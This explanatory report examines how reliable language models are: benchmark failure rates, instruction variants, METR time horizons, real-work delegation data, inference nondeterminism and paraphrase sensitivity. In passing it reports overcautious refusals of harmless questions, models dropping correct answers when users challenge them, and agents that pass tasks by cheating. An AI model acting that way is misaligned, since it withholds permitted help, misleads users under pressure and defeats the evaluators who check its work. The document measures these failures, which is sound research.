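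The test's scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a user will see a mistake, because the test does not measure what share of ordinary questions would pass this filter. If one easy question in 100 would pass it, and a model failed 2 per cent of those questions and none of the others, the model would fail only one easy question in 5,000.

Question selection may also put the panel models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5 was on the panel, so a question it tends to misread could have entered the test for that reason. A weakness unique to a later model could not have affected the selection. Sixteen of the 18 main models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so comparisons among those 16 are fairer than comparisons with the panel.

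Refusals also affect some scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of attempts, although the questions were harmless. If the researchers had counted every refusal and unfinished answer as correct, its family score would have been 67.4 per cent instead of 63.0.

### Reworded questions

Concern about rewording grew after *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and usually fell when the numbers changed. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In one problem about picking kiwis, the researchers added that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five from the total.

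Leading models now handle variants of simple mathematical and rule-following questions far better. Humanity's First Exam has 40 families of such questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on them, which corresponds to one mistake in 960 answers. The variants were about as easy as the originals for the twelve best models. These results show progress on questions similar to those in *GSM-Symbolic*, but not on that test itself.

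In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model still either answered a familiar version of the question, missing the detail that made it different, or accepted a false assumption. For instance, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition has been changed.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested models on instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words. They wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts. Three reworded the prompt, three added a requirement, and three changed the original requirement or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words instead. A model earned credit for a prompt only if it met the requirements in the original and all nine variants, with one attempt at each.

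GPT-5 followed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts but followed every prompt in only 78.4 per cent of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3 per cent. The drop was 54.7 per cent for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer's newer models generally did better than its older ones. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 71.0 per cent of the groups, compared with 57.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, its predecessor of the same size.

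The drop in GPT-5's score does not show that rewording made it less accurate, because requiring all ten answers in a group to be right lowers the score even if the variants are no harder. A model that had a 97.6 per cent chance of getting each prompt right, independently of the others, would also get all ten right in 78.4 per cent of groups, and 97.6 per cent is higher than GPT-5's accuracy on the originals. The result does show that a model can follow one version of an instruction and still fail on at least one of nine similar ones.

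Most models handled rephrased prompts well but made more mistakes when a prompt added or changed a requirement, which can make the task slightly harder. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

Dong and colleagues also used a checking program to choose among several answers to each prompt. With three attempts per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B did better on complete groups than Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt. More reasoning usually helped too, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

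### Does a right answer survive a challenge?

A user can also object to a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they sent it eight challenges in random order. These included asking whether it was sure, saying that most people disagreed, and proposing a specific wrong answer.

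The table gives results for five of the models. The last column is the share of all 700 questions on which the first answer and all eight later ones were right.

| Model | First answer right | Right first answers kept through all eight challenges | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 94.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 85.8% | 79.3% |
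| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 47.7% | 45.3% |

The newer GPT and Grok models were more likely than their predecessors to change a right answer at least once. Grok-4.1 initially answered more questions correctly than Grok-3, but it changed enough of those answers that the two ended with almost the same accuracy. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models and was the most likely to change a right answer.

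GPT-5.1 was right in 98.9 per cent of its replies to challenges, and models that switched to a wrong answer usually returned to the right one. Eight of the nine models did better than the older GPT-4o on a score that gives most weight to the earliest replies. Proposing a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective for most of them.

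The researchers also tried writing the model's measured confidence into the conversation, a defence that had worked on earlier models. It did not help GPT-5.1, and random numbers worked slightly better than the real ones. The measured confidence had a discrimination score of only 0.57, barely better than guessing.

These results show that a newer version of a model can be more accurate at first but less steady under pressure. All of the models tested predate the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations, so the results do not show how the newest models respond.

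### Is the failure rate levelling off?

On Humanity's First Exam, most newer models fail much less often than their predecessors. The table compares models at the highest reasoning effort tested. None of these models was in the panels used to select the questions.

| Older and newer model | Failure rate on single attempts | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.8% → 2.7% | 54.2% → 86.9% |
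| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | 18.4% → 5.3% | 39.0% → 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 24.1% → 25.2% | 28.6% → 25.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2% → 2.2% | 83.4% → 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 → Sonnet 5.5 | 33.4% → 8.3% | 32.9% → 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 18.7% → 8.8% | 47.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | 14.3% → 6.6% | 49.7% → 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.2% → 12.9% | 44.7% → 56.8% |

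The failure rate fell nearly fivefold for Sol, fourfold for Sonnet, and by about half for Opus and Fable. Luna, OpenAI's small model, did not improve. The smallest models from the three companies also made 111 of the 132 mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

Larger models are not always better. Google's mid-range model, Gemini 4 Neon, had a higher family score than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (85.8 per cent against 80.5 per cent), although the difference is within the margin of error.

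The strongest models may have stopped improving on prompts they fail repeatedly. The average chance of failing a prompt four times in a row was 2.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 2.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's gain came from prompts that the older one solved only some of the time. Hardly any of those remain, so GPT-6.2 Astra can improve much further only by solving prompts that it now always fails. Nearly half of the families containing these prompts are outside the vision category, so better vision alone would not be enough.

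Flawed questions could also make the failure rate appear to have a floor. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong for all 18 models and judged that 3 per cent of them might be correct, or about 0.3 per cent of all attempts. These cases could explain a large part of the best model's failure rate only if they were concentrated on the few prompts it fails.

Two closely related models are too few to establish a lasting limit. The chance of failing a prompt four times in a row fell from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.6 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, so failures that persist across attempts in one generation can still disappear in the next. No model has reached zero, and a slowdown near 2 per cent on questions chosen because models find them hard is weak evidence of where the failure rate on ordinary easy questions might settle.

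## How long a task can models finish at 80 per cent success or better?

The strongest models rarely fail questions that take a person a minute, but they are far less reliable on work that takes hours. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about twelve hours, but 80 per cent of the time only at tasks of roughly one to two hours. Newer models can finish longer tasks, yet the agents that do real research inside OpenAI and Google seem to reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 10 to 15 minutes.

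### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. These people know nothing about the project beforehand, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. A colleague who knew the project would probably be quicker.

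The version of the test METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR has no usable human times for 29 per cent of them and relies on an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times. Software marks every attempt as a pass or fail, and METR's staff look for agents that passed by cheating.

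METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, because the expression equals one half when t = h. The slope, b, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer: each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by 2^b. Setting the expression equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

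T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 80 per cent success, the bracket equals one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon if b is 1, and a tenth of it if b is 0.6.

The 50 per cent success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's horizon therefore depends at least as much on which tasks it can do as on how consistently it does them. Someone who repeatedly gives GPT-5 the same two-hour job is likely to see it succeed every time or fail every time.

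### Horizons from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra

The table shows METR's estimates for seven models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the 2026 version of the test and the others from the original one.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | about 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
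| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

Both horizons grew greatly, but not always at the same rate. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon doubled while the 80 per cent horizon rose by two minutes. For years the 50 per cent horizon was around 4 or 5 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, but for the two Opus models it was more than 10 times as long.

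In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon fell to just under 12 hours, and the ratio of that horizon to its 80 per cent horizon fell to about 11. That is still more than twice the ratio for o3, but much of the increase comes from how METR fits the curve. Taken at face value, the increase would mean that the newest models had become better at long tasks without becoming correspondingly dependable on shorter ones.

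By then the test was also becoming too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6. In January, before METR published that estimate, Cotra expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

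METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

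GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about 40 hours. If that is a 50 per cent horizon, as METR's main figures are, and it is 4 to 14 times the model's 80 per cent horizon, then the 80 per cent horizon is about 3 to 10 hours. The published ratios are too varied to give a narrower estimate.

The models did worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week applies to tasks whose results someone can check, and is little guide to how well models would do the rest of a week's work.

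### What the formula implies for 99 per cent

METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 per cent, but its formula gives one for any success rate. GPT-5's pair is enough to find the slope. Its 50 per cent horizon is 137 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.48. Since that ratio equals 4^(1/b), 1/b is ln(5.48)/ln(4), or about 1.23, and b is about 0.81. At 99 per cent, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is

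137 minutes × (1/99)^1.23 ≈ 0.49 minutes, or 29 seconds

By the same method, GPT-5's 90 per cent horizon is about 9 minutes and its 99.9 per cent horizon under two seconds.

For other models, the formula gives implausible 99 per cent horizons of 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 seconds for o3, 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 9 seconds for the first estimate of Opus 4.6. These figures imply that the 99 per cent horizon shrank by three quarters between February 2025 and February 2026, while the 50 per cent horizon grew nearly fifteenfold and the models improved at almost everything else.

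The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top, middle and bottom of the success curve separately. METR points out that getting better at very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80 per cent horizon, even if the model has not become worse at anything. The 99 per cent horizon lies much further from the middle of the same curve. To measure it properly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole test contains, and far fewer than 1 per cent of them could be allowed to be faulty. If 2 per cent were impossible because of a mistake in the task, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

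### Why failures on short tasks distort the curve

Strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures can distort METR's curve. Suppose a model's 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours. With a slope of 1, the curve predicts that the model will fail a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts, compared with about once in 53 with a slope of 0.6. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which heavily penalises any curve that gives a very low probability to a result that occurred. A few failures on one-minute tasks can therefore lower the slope. The flatter curve then predicts more failures on one-hour tasks and more successes on 30-hour tasks, whether or not the model's results on those tasks support this.

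To measure this effect, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical record is strictly better than the real one, but the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. The 50 per cent horizon was then a little over 4 times the 80 per cent horizon, about the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the formula, the 99 per cent horizon would rise from under 20 seconds to about four minutes.

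So the rise in the ratio is weak evidence that newer models are less consistent relative to their ability. It could reflect a few failures on tasks far shorter than either horizon. Those failures are real and matter to anyone who wants very high reliability, but they don't show how often the model fails at one-hour tasks.

METR tried several other curves on the same data. Some gave all models the same slope, some allowed more failures on short tasks, and some, such as a rolling average, assumed no formula. Between reasonable methods, the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50 per cent horizon and raised the 80 per cent horizon. The choice of curve generally mattered less for other models, which were further from the limits of the test.

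The common slope did best in METR's test on unseen tasks. If it is right, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, and its apparent growth in the table is noise. Nguyen and Fithian independently tested the common slope with data on 26 models, and it did better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. In their results, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises again above 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80 per cent horizons of 2025 were mostly between 15 and 30 minutes, where a small change in a model's ability can change its horizon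 a lot, so a large change in the horizon may mean little.

### A ceiling of 99.5 per cent

Another variant applies the 99.5 per cent cap that METR took from human failure rates, by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. With c for the ceiling, the horizon becomes

T_p = h × (c/p − 1)^(1/b)

where h is now the length at which the uncapped curve reaches one half. At 80 per cent this makes little direct difference, since the bracket changes only from 0.250 to 0.244. The main effect is indirect. Because the ceiling accounts for some failures on short tasks, the rest of the curve can be steeper.

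At 99 per cent the bracket halves, from 0.0101 to 0.0051. The curve with a ceiling never rises above 99.5 per cent, so it gives no horizon for higher success rates. The original formula always gives a length at which a model would be 99.9 per cent reliable, even if it is a fraction of a second. The two formulas differ on whether models can reach 99.9 per cent on short tasks because of the assumptions built into them. METR found that the curves with and without a ceiling predicted unseen tasks about equally well, so its data can't settle the question.

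### Errors in the task lengths

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the longest tasks in the test, which inflates the strongest models' 50 per cent horizon. Random errors in task length also affect the 80 per cent horizon, but they lower it. Correcting for these errors might cut the 50 per cent horizon by about 30 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by about 20 per cent, but METR could not rule out no change, or a change twice as large.

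The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Having seen the answers in training could also explain such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

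*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Any estimate at this level depends on how it treats tasks that take people the same time but differ in difficulty for a model. A model may have an 80 per cent chance of finishing a typical one-hour task but a much lower average success rate across all one-hour tasks, because some are nearly impossible for it. The average is the relevant figure for a user who can't tell in advance which tasks the model will find hard.

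### Comparing models with people

People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring 80 per cent success may hold models to a higher standard than skilled people meet. If the trend in METR's data on people continues to month-long tasks, people would succeed at only about 3 per cent of them. An alternative is to measure the longest task on which a model is at least as likely to succeed as a person.

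By this measure GPT-5 did better than its official horizon suggests. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 2.3 hours, but it matched or beat METR's human testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The limit is the point at which the two success curves cross. If the model has horizon h₁ and slope b₁, and people have horizon h₂ and slope b₂, the curves cross at the length t for which

ln t = (b₁ ln h₁ − b₂ ln h₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

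The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so when they are nearly equal, a tiny change in either one moves the crossing enormously. For Claude Opus 4.5 the formula gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It would have given 36 minutes if properly motivated people had done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

Better data on how often people succeed would make it easier to compare them with models. METR notes that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their success rates probably understate what a committed employee would achieve. But even a good comparison would measure something different from the 80 per cent horizon. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it will fail, because its failures do the same damage even if a new hire would fail just as often.

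### OpenAI's data on delegated research

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check, while research inside an AI company is messier. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

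Two months later OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But the agents still failed or needed help more than half the time on a morning's work, so they evidently don't usually complete a few days' work, even though they can.

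METR's formula converts these figures into rough horizons. If we take the middle of each range as about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the curve through the October figures has a slope of 0.66, a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give a slope of 1, a 50 per cent horizon of 51 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 13 minutes.

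On this calculation, the length of task that agents finish 50 per cent of the time more than doubled, while the length they finish 80 per cent of the time hardly changed. A curve through two points is weak evidence for this, and both 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than any task in the table. But the pattern resembles METR's, in which the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons also grew as models improved.

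A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average of the two results would misstate the agents' reliability at both kinds of work. METR also found large differences between fields, with horizons for using a computer by sight, clicking on what appears on the screen, 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

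### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

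The models met about two thirds of the requirements in Epoch's marking scheme. This score differs from a success rate like METR's because an article that meets two thirds of its requirements may still need a person to rewrite it. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up whether AI could do Epoch's work as "not yet".

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. A model can therefore lead on tests and still produce work its users would not accept as finished. Eleven tasks at one organisation can't show how common this is, and Epoch did not sort them by length, so they give no time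 horizon.

### Are benchmark horizons far too long?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from tests with OpenAI's data and with similar figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. METR had not measured all the models involved, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

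At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that METR's formula gives for the company's October data.

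Naam's explanation is that test designers choose tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's own research supports this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole of their work than when software tested it. Real work also depends on knowledge of earlier conversations and decisions, which an agent may not have.

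In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. The conversion is weakest where the ratio is largest, because METR's 2026 test had no task longer than 30 hours and could hardly confirm an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. But a gap remains without the index. METR directly measured Opus 4.6 at one to two hours in February, five to ten times the 12 minutes at OpenAI eight months later.

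Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR counts the hours of people who are new to the project, while researchers who know it well would probably finish the same tasks sooner. A task that counts as two hours at METR might count as one at OpenAI. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 33.

The data from OpenAI and Google could also miss the best agents if Anthropic's models are far ahead, but Epoch's tests give little sign of a large lead among released models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on its index in October, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on its tests of real work. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. It reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, but "led" here means completing most of a task under human supervision, a looser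 standard than finishing without help.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong and no one could succeed. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its test, but they are a normal part of research. If a share u of tasks is impossible, the success rate cannot exceed 1 − u, and METR's formula for a ceiling applies. With the slope of 0.66 from OpenAI's October figures, the 80 per cent horizon shrinks almost threefold if a tenth of tasks are impossible. It shrinks 33-fold at 18 per cent, which would account for the whole of Naam's ratio for OpenAI, and at 20 per cent there is no 80 per cent horizon.

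An 80 per cent horizon is therefore a poor way to compare a clean test with messy work, because a modest number of impossible tasks can dominate the result. But impossible tasks can't account for the gap at 50 per cent. Making the same 18 per cent of tasks impossible would only about halve that horizon, whereas GPT-6 Astra's working week on METR's test is some 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Agents do seem to manage much shorter tasks in practice than on tests, although the ratio is probably well below Naam's highest.

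The real-work figures are also hard to interpret because the tasks people delegate change. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder tasks of the same length, so its success rate can stay flat while it improves. They may also learn which tasks suit it, which raises the success rate without the agent improving. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and the published averages do not show which effect was larger. To find out, OpenAI could give old and new agents the same random sample of researchers' tasks and have people attempt those that both fail.

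## What makes a model's answers vary, and what reduces the variation?

A model can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next because software samples its tokens at random, rounding varies with server load, and people word the same request differently. A small early difference can then lead to a different line of reasoning. Engineers can eliminate the random sampling and the rounding differences, but the model may then give the same wrong answer every time. Larger models and longer reasoning make answers to mathematics problems less sensitive to wording, and training can make a model succeed often at tasks it used to complete only occasionally.

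### Sampling

Much of the variation is deliberate, and a setting called *temperature* controls it. If a model assigns probability p to a token, the software draws that token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent for two tokens become 69 and 31 per cent, and as T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the more likely token approaches 100 per cent.

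If the token with a 60 per cent probability is the mistake, lowering the temperature raises the error rate to 69 per cent at T = 0.5 and to 100 per cent at zero. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and warn that this may overstate the reliability of models that are most accurate at a higher temperature.

### Why a busy server gives different answers

Even at temperature zero, services that run language models can return different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes this mainly to the changing number of requests on the server. The paper says it is mostly wrong to blame the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as a common explanation does. When a GPU repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same result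 each time.

1. GPUs store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
2. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. To keep the GPU busy, its programs split up long sums differently for small and large batches.
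3. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same request can produce slightly different token probabilities at different times.
4. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one comes first. The model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight continued with "New York City".

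The researchers then rewrote the programs for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new programs increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, but the researchers had not put much work into making them fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this fix.

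The fix guarantees the same output only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses also vary with the number and version of the GPUs. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and change the final answer.

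Making a model's output identical every time does not make it correct. If a deterministic server's answer contains a mistake, all 1,000 copies contain it. Differing answers can also all be right, as with Feynman's two birthplaces, since Queens is part of New York City. Suppose the imaginary Model A, which has a 95 per cent chance of solving each task, ran on a deterministic server with its random draws fixed in advance. It would solve the same 95 or so of 100 tasks every time and fail the rest every time, just like Model B. Its pass^20 would rise from 36 to about 95 per cent, but its success rate would stay the same and retrying a failed task would no longer help.

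Deterministic output helps an engineer reproduce a fault or an auditor check how a system reached a decision. But it does not ensure that two customers who phrase the same question differently will get the same answer, because their inputs differ.

### How much does wording matter?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how wording affects models' answers with the temperature at zero. It tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH-500.

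GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. Software discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and two separate models checked that the meaning had not changed. People then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of originals and paraphrases, and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the set, had exactly the same meaning.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points between the original questions and the paraphrases, but results on individual questions changed much more. The researchers' *mismatch rate* is the share of questions where the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a mismatch rate of 23 per cent, but its accuracy was exactly the same whether scored on the original wording or on the most common result, because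 its gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 answered 76 per cent of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly. It was right in every wording on 59 per cent of the questions and in at least one wording on 86 per cent.

In the main results, a majority vote over the wordings was less accurate than the original wording alone in 39 of 52 combinations of model and question set. The models may have seen the original questions in training, and some of the paraphrases were faulty.

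Faghih and colleagues report more success when a model wrote its own paraphrases before answering. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but most of those models also guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell.

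### Are larger models steadier?

To separate the effects of size and reasoning, Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with long reasoning off and on. The table gives each model's mismatch rate without reasoning, then with it.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% |
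| 1.7 billion | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% |

Averaged over the four sets, the mismatch rate fell from 18 per cent for the smallest model, with or without reasoning, to about 10 per cent for the largest without reasoning and 9 per cent with it. Most of the improvement had occurred by 8 billion parameters. Reasoning reduced mismatches at every size on TruthfulQA and both mathematics sets. The comparison between the two modes is approximate because they cover different numbers of questions. For example, the largest model's TruthfulQA results cover 388 questions without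 reasoning and 275 with it.

Faulty paraphrases cause some of the strongest models' remaining mismatches. When the researchers kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, the mismatch rate of the largest Qwen3 model without reasoning fell from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by half to 1.35 per cent. The smallest Qwen3 model stayed near 18 per cent, so the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models widened slightly.

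The exception is SimpleQA, where, without reasoning, the smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate. But it got none of the original questions right and declined to answer 90 per cent of them, and the mismatch rate counts repeated failure or abstention as consistency. With reasoning, its mismatch rate rose to 28 per cent, mainly because it attempted more questions and nearly always answered them wrongly.

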